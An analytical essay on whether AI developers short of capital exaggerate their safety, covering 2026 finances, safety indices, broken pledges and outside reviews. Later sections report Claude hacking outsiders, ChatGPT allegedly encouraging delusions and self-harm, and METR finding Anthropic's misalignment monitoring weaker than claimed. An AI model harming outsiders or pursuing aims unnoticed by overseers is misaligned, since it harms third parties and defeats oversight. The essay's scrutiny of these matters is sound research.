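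The shares then closed at just over $97 on their first day, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic could probably have charged more. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

There are limits to what investors will pay for a stake in an AI developer. In October, Tully reported that people expected the sale to value Anthropic at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, but the final valuation was about $1.5 trillion.

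OpenAI's position is harder to judge. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, the company reported in October that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. It has also started to show advertisements in ChatGPT, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called a last resort. OpenAI looks like it is under pressure to find revenue, although very profitable companies sell advertisements too, and in August it expected only about $1 billion a year from them, which is small compared with its losses. None of this shows that investors have refused it money.

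### The usual measures would get this wrong

Take an invented developer that uses up cash equal to 40% of its assets each year, pays no dividend and has little debt. It holds 60% of its assets in cash, and its Q (roughly its market value divided by the book value of its assets) is 8. The table gives its score on the KZ index, first in a boom and then after investors have lost interest, when it has spent most of its cash and had to borrow:

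| | Boom: ratio | Boom: adds | Drought: ratio | Drought: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | −0.40 | +0.401 | −0.40 | +0.401 |
| Dividends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash | 0.60 | −0.789 | 0.10 | −0.132 |
| Leverage | 0.10 | +0.314 | 0.40 | +1.256 |
| Q | 8 | +2.264 | 1.5 | +0.425 |
| **KZ score** | | **2.19** | | **1.95** |

In the boom, the valuation adds 2.26, which is more than the total score. This developer would count as constrained on the index largely because investors value it highly. In the drought, it scores lower even though it is actually short of money.

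A Q of 8 is plausible. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have a Q of about 8 if its assets had a book value of $190 billion.

The index of size and age does no better. Anthropic would score −3.16 with its assets (in millions of dollars) capped and its age set to zero as a newly listed firm. A company with $200 million in assets that has been listed for 15 years would score −3.30, so the index would rank Anthropic as slightly more constrained than the smaller company. Testing whether constrained AI developers make emptier safety claims will require a better measure than either of these, such as the terms on which each developer last raised money.

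### Which environmental findings apply?

During the share boom of the late 1990s, responsibility ratings improved at firms that had been financially constrained before it. If AI developers behaved the same way, those that had been short of money would spend more on safety after raising it in 2026. But Anthropic already had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so its share sale probably didn't pay for any safety work that it couldn't have afforded before. A small developer that had struggled to raise money and then succeeded would be a better test.

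Rapid growth describes these companies much better than a shortage of money does. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and OpenAI's rose by nearly 50% in a single quarter. Cohn and Deryugina found that companies had more spills when their sales grew faster, and Kim and Lyon found that growing utilities overstated their emission cuts. Neither result depends on a shortage of money, since a rich company can also expand faster than it can train staff or test equipment. The result on spills applies more easily to AI developers than the one on overstatement. Kim and Lyon think that utilities exaggerated because they needed permits for new plants, and a developer doesn't usually need a permit to release a new model. The size of either effect can't be applied to AI developers, because no utility grows twelvefold in a year.

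Heavy debt was associated with more workplace injuries in the United States and more concealed penalties in China. Anthropic's closest equivalent to heavy debt is its contracts for computing capacity. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The payments are unlikely to be even, but spread evenly they would be about $45 billion a year, compared with revenue now running at $68 billion a year.

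Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion of contracts listed in its October filing. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of its customers, by contrast, pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic's fixed commitments were therefore about 40 times the revenue it could count on. The company says in the filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet them. Competition makes that harder, and price cuts and discounts already reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

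The KZ index would leave out most of this, because it counts debt but not promises to buy something later. Suppose the invented developer in the boom had also signed purchase contracts worth twice its debt and equity combined. Counting these as debt would raise its leverage from 0.10 to 0.70 and its score from 2.19 to 4.07.

A funding drought is the closest parallel to the credit crisis of 2007, after which spills and injuries rose at firms whose loans fell due at the wrong moment. No leading developer was in that position in late 2026. OpenAI would probably feel a drought first, because it spends more than twice what it earns. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then added most of the proceeds from its share sale. Anthropic could keep going for a long time if investors lost interest but customers stayed. If customers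 left too, it would still owe payments on computing contracts that can't be cancelled, and safety research would be much easier to cut.

Financial trouble could also spread from one developer to another. SpaceX's AI segment spent $16.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue. Part of that revenue comes from leasing computing capacity, reportedly to Anthropic and Google among others (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). If Anthropic had to cut spending, SpaceX could lose a large customer just as investors became nervous about the whole industry.

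Google, Microsoft and Meta are much less exposed to a funding shortage, but that doesn't guarantee they will spend their money on safety. Eckberg found that European companies with more cash faced more serious accusations of greenwashing, and Bowen argued that rich firms can use their spare resources to protect themselves from pressure to change.

### Computing capacity as a second constraint

Training a new model, answering customers and testing whether a model is safe all use the same chips. A developer with plenty of money can still have too few chips.

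Anthropic seems to have too few chips. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity under short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A company that has to pay much more for each additional unit of computing capacity is constrained in the same sense as a firm that has to pay much more for each additional dollar it raises. Anthropic doesn't seem to be short of money, though, since it was able to sell more shares than planned, at a higher price.

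Hong and colleagues' model applies to chips as well as money. Their limit, Γ, becomes the computing capacity a developer divides between products and safety research. If capacity is scarce and very useful for products, safety research gets little or none, however much cash the developer holds.

Judging by Anthropic's accounts, that pull could be strong. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, or about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar spent. If customers want more than Anthropic can supply, moving a dollar's worth of capacity from them to a safety experiment could cost it several dollars in sales. The $6.80 is an average, though, and serving one more customer may bring in less.

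Safety research may compete more with developing the next model than with serving current customers. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development over the same six months, four times the cost of serving customers. That total covers all kinds of research, so it doesn't show how much went to safety.

Raising more money helps only slowly, because data centres take time to build. Even a company with spare capacity, such as SpaceX, gives up rent when it uses chips for safety tests, because it could lease them to other companies. Some safety measures, such as refusing to sell to dangerous customers, need hardly any chips, so a shortage of capacity is no excuse for neglecting them.

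### What Anthropic tells shareholders about the cost of safety

A company that sells shares to the public has to list the main risks to its business and can be sued if it leaves one out. The list is therefore a useful place to look for what safety might cost. It doesn't prove that the company spends anything on safety, because a warning is easy to write and protects the company if something goes wrong.

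Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) begins by telling investors that their interests won't always come first. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that the dispute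 could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The refusal is closer to a costly signal than any pledge, although it concerns who may use the models, not how much the company spends to make them safe.

The November amendment adds a risk that is more directly about safety rules. Anthropic now tells investors that its models may soon speed up AI research enough to meet a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling the dangers of more capable models. Rijo says this could trigger extra safety rules. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company's core business plan is to have its AI improve its AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The extra rules would therefore apply to work that Anthropic thinks it can't slow down without falling behind.

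Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. He thinks it will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. If he is right, Anthropic resembles the utilities that understated their emission cuts to avoid worrying shareholders, except that Anthropic was doing well at the time. However, this is one commentator's reading, and Anthropic does warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which counts against the claim that it plays down the danger.

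Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. That matters even for a developer with plenty of money, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. They lose nothing extra if the damage exceeds that amount, so they have no financial reason to pay to prevent the excess.

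## Do the AI developers most in need of capital make the emptiest safety claims?

There is no good evidence that they do. No published study seems to have tested this, and the nearest evidence shows no clear link between a developer's finances and its safety conduct. In 2026 OpenAI, which had the largest known losses, scored higher on safety than Google and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world.

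*Safety-washing*, the AI equivalent of greenwashing, means making a developer's safety work or an AI system's safety look better than it is. To test whether a need for capital causes it, a researcher would have to know what each developer claims, how it behaves and how easily it can raise money. Outsiders can see most of the claims and some of the finances, but very little of the behaviour.

### Safety scores and finances

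The best-known outside scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine developers up to June 2026, and seven experts graded them in six areas, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

The table sets the overall scores beside each developer's main source of money. It also shows the grades for two of the areas, converted to numbers, and the difference between them:

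| Developer | Main source of money | Overall score | Information sharing | Current harms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors and customers, with ample cash | 2.66 | 3.3 | 2.7 | +0.6 |
| OpenAI | Investors, with large losses | 2.28 | 2.7 | 2.0 | +0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Profitable parent company | 2.01 | 2.7 | 2.0 | +0.7 |
| Meta | Its own profits | 1.32 | 1.3 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
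| Z.ai | Investors | 0.88 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Profitable parent company | 0.87 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| xAI | SpaceX | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek | A Chinese hedge fund | 0.47 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mistral | Investors | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |

Google, Meta and Alibaba can pay for AI from the profits of older businesses. Their average overall score is 1.40, compared with 1.21 for the other six developers. This difference fits the hypothesis but could easily be due to chance. Of the 84 ways to pick three developers out of nine, 30 give an average of at least 1.40. The comparison also depends on how one classifies xAI and DeepSeek, which have wealthy backers. Without them, the four developers that rely on investors average 1.54, which is higher than the profitable companies' average.

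A good score may also partly reflect good communication. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information, couldn't verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. It also sent every developer a survey, and the five that answered have the five highest scores. Answering counted towards the score, and the answers gave the experts more safety work to credit. A developer that did little safety work could therefore outscore one that did more, if it described its work better.

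The last column of the table roughly follows greenwashing researchers in subtracting performance from disclosure. The information-sharing grade stands in for disclosure, and the current-harms grade, which reflects safety tests and real incidents, stands in for performance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same gap despite their very different finances. xAI has the widest gap, but much of it comes from the scale, which counts an F as 0 and a D-minus as 0.7. The grades show no sign of a link with finances, but they are too coarse to rule one out.

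In the index, the institute also concludes that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on new laws. These three companies have very different finances.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangers and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept that part of the commitment. The average score was about 53%.

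Wang and colleagues did not compare the scores with the companies' finances, but it is easy to do roughly. Ten of the companies were listed on a stock exchange and made a profit in 2024. The other six were start-ups that depended on investors:

| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable listed companies | Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Apple 13% | 52% |
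| Start-ups | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Cohere 43%, Inflection 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 53% |

The averages are almost identical. Apple, which made its commitments later than the others, lowers the listed companies' average. Without Apple, that average is 57%.

The start-ups' scores offer some support for the hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised far more money than the other four, and they average 82%, compared with 38% for the rest. But some commitments made little sense for some companies. For example, several of the 16 companies mostly didn't develop models, so they had little reason to publish plans for protecting models. Smaller companies also tend to publish fewer documents of any kind.

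Companies were much more likely to document some promises than others. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also a form of advertising. Only Anthropic documented a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had adequate resources or authority. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, did neither. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, but the pattern is also roughly what one would expect if companies mainly kept the promises that cost them least, whatever their finances.

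### Start-ups that act on their principles

The closest thing to a test of the hypothesis is a survey of small AI companies from early 2021. In *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) asked start-ups whether they had a set of ethical AI principles, and whether those principles had ever led them to turn down business, stop using some of their training data or dismiss an employee. The survey therefore separates symbolic from substantive action.

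In the main analysis, 58% of the start-ups had principles, and more than half of those had acted on them by taking at least one of these steps. The first row of the table gives the share of all start-ups that took each step. The other rows show how many percentage points more or less likely a start-up with a particular resource was to take that step. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

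| | Had principles | Turned down business | Dropped training data | Dismissed an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All start-ups | 58% | 23% | 21% | 7% |
| Raised funding before 2020 | −6 | +13 | −7 | +1 |
| Worked with a technology firm to get data | **+23** | **+23** | **+15** | **+10** |
| Had experience with EU privacy law | **+24** | +8 | **+18** | +5 |

If a shortage of money led to empty principles, funded start-ups should have acted on their principles more often. They were somewhat more likely to turn down business, but that result is significant only at the 10% level, and they were no more likely to take either of the other costly steps. Impink (2024) still argues, in slides from a later talk, that ethical conduct is expensive for start-ups because they lack spare resources. That is plausible, but the survey provides little evidence for it.

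In the study's main analysis, start-ups that had raised later rounds from institutional investors were 25 points less likely to adopt principles, although the abstract says they were more likely. The abstract's claim seems to be based on a separate estimate for start-ups that had both this kind of funding and funding from before 2020. But when the estimates are added together, even these start-ups are about 17 points less likely to have principles than start-ups with neither.

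A partnership with a technology firm mattered much more than funding. Like a borrower with a watchful bank, a start-up that depends on a larger company for data could lose something it needs if it behaves badly. This dependence may have made the start-ups more careful. But technology firms may also have chosen partners that were already careful, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

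Only 6% of the companies contacted took part, and they reported on their own conduct. The questions were mostly about bias and privacy, and the average start-up had 36 employees. The results are therefore weak evidence about a company that spends billions of dollars on a model and worries about catastrophes.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

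Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". In May 2024, Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it.

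This looks like a clear case of talk without action, but a lack of money probably wasn't the cause. Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI six months before the promise. Chips were scarce throughout the industry, and OpenAI also needed them to serve ChatGPT's users. The episode therefore fits the idea that a shortage of computing capacity crowds out safety research even at a developer that can raise money.

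The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the capacity OpenAI had in 2023, not of whatever it acquired later. If capacity then grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the total.

OpenAI's managers may have intended to keep the promise and then found that products needed the chips, but nobody outside the company knows. Because the promise included a number, it is one of the few AI safety promises that anyone can say was broken. A developer that had promised only to "invest heavily in safety" could have treated its researchers the same way without breaking its word. A count of broken promises would therefore make developers that promise something specific look worse than those that stay vague.

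### Why developers loosened their safety frameworks

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what dangers they test for and how they will respond if a model is dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if a model came too close to a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had created a lasting replacement.

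Competition is the main reason developers loosen their safety commitments. Anthropic's framework once committed the company to pause regardless of what others did, but the third version says only that it will consider a pause, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's framework leaves room to relax requirements in response to rivals' behaviour. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange about Anthropic's changes between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defends the new version as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively as a leading developer, which gives it a reason not to pause alone.

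Google and Meta loosened their pledges too, so a shortage of capital can't be the whole explanation. It could still have added to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to loosen theirs, because both rely on investors who may leave if the companies fall behind.

Loosening a promise isn't the same as safety-washing. If a developer has promised to pause but privately knows that it won't, withdrawing the promise makes its claims more accurate without changing its conduct. A researcher who counted withdrawn pledges would miss Mistral and DeepSeek, which had no framework to loosen, and would conclude that the developers with the best safety scores were the worst offenders.

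Pledges that depend on what rivals do are closer to empty talk. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each of these pauses would take effect only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, agreed to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Such a pledge requires nothing of a developer until that happens, so a careless developer can make it as easily as a careful one. The pledge would also look the same if a developer sincerely believed that stopping alone would do no good.

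### Safety measures that cost money

Some developers have given up sales or useful capabilities for safety, which is hard to explain if their claims are empty. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because the model was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could fix weaknesses in their own software. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, sometimes for less than $50 a run.

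The danger seems to have been at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure how much the model helped to find flaws.

Anthropic could also have had commercial reasons for restricting Mythos. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising for its abilities, and the company filed to sell shares to the public later that year. Anthropic was also short of chips. If customers were already using all its capacity, sales of Mythos would partly have replaced sales of other models, so the restriction may have cost less than it appeared to. The restriction was also temporary. In June, Anthropic put a similar model on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

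Amodei says Anthropic did several things in the previous year that were good for safety but costly to the company, including delaying Mythos, using strict filters against biological weapons, supporting a California law on AI safety and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. Calvin lists some of the company's less admirable actions, including the loosened framework, a draft federal law that would have overridden important parts of state law, and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later retracted the letter, and Amodei accepts that the company could have handled it better.

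Of these, the letter comes closest to a misleading safety claim. But Anthropic had plenty of cash, so a lack of money probably didn't motivate it.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer with much less capital than the leading American ones, is another counterexample. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

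This was a real change to the product, but not necessarily an expensive one, because few ordinary customers need help with cyberattacks. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments, since US security agencies had accused the company the month before of copying American models on a large scale.

Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can now run the model without Moonshot's supervision, so the company can't block dangerous requests as Anthropic can. Removing the material beforehand is one of the few precautions that still has an effect after release, although a determined user could train the model on similar material again. Outsiders can check the lower hacking score themselves, but to check the higher one they would need Moonshot to publish the version that achieved it too.

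### An outside review of Anthropic's low-risk claim

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. The steps in its argument include the claims that the models probably can't do much serious harm in secret, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

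METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

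Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the evidence for it was weaker than a reader of the public report would have thought. This matters more as models improve, because an argument that relies on their limited abilities will stop working, and Anthropic would then need the part of the argument that METR found inadequate.

The review appeared six days before Anthropic filed to sell shares. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, and a company that only wanted to reassure investors would have had a reason to, but Anthropic did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Judging companies by reviews like this is also a problem because the public may never see the ones that companies veto.

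Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic did withhold information, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could help other developers advance faster.

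That may well be true, and it would be a good reason for secrecy on safety as well as commercial grounds. But readers can't judge whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough to do this job. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, it shares a building with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR's criticisms show it is willing to publish unwelcome findings, but it can't make Anthropic act on them.

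### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In the environmental research, official records were a useful check on what companies said about themselves. Lawsuits may eventually do the same for AI. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.

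OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The suits seem to fit the hypothesis, since they concern the public claims of OpenAI, the developer that was losing the most money. However, ChatGPT has an enormous number of users, and a company with more users will have more harmful incidents even if its product is no more dangerous than others. Google, which has plenty of money, also faces suits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. A fairer comparison would use the number of proven false claims per user, but no such figures exist yet.

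### How far does the comparison with pollution hold?

AI developers face similar incentives, because one that needs money has a reason to exaggerate its safety if investors care about safety. But there is no agreed way to measure how safe a developer is. A factory's toxic releases can be weighed, and Goetz could check companies' figures against the government's air monitors. The worst AI accidents haven't happened, so a developer with no catastrophes may be careful or just lucky. Even METR's researchers, who saw confidential information, weren't sure they would have recognised a higher risk. Without a reliable measure of performance, researchers can't calculate how far a developer's claims exceed it.

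Safety can also be part of what a developer sells, whereas a steel mill's filters don't change the steel its customers get. Customers care whether an AI model follows instructions and keeps data private, so even a developer that is short of money has a reason to pay for that kind of safety. It has much less incentive to prevent harm to people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warns that companies present their products as safer than others when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. A developer may truthfully advertise a reliable product and leave the impression that it has also dealt with catastrophic risks.

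AI developers also differ in who works for them and who controls them. Many researchers joined because they worry about the technology, and they can easily find work elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic soon after he left OpenAI. A developer that breaks its promises can therefore lose staff it badly needs long before a court or regulator acts. Anthropic's founders say safety is the reason the company exists, and Mowshowitz notes that a special share lets them largely control it. They therefore have less to fear from impatient shareholders than the managers of an American utility did. But their control protects safety only as long as they care about it, and they also want Anthropic to stay among the leading developers.

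Finally, it isn't clear which claims attract money. Some investors may prefer a developer that seems careful, because an accident could bring lawsuits or strict new laws. Others may prefer one that moves fast and treats safety as a minor cost. A warning may also help to sell shares, because investors may infer that a technology that could threaten humanity must be very powerful. A steel company, by contrast, is unlikely to attract investors by warning about its pollution. So a developer that needs capital might exaggerate its safety, play it down or exaggerate the danger, depending on which investors it hopes to attract.
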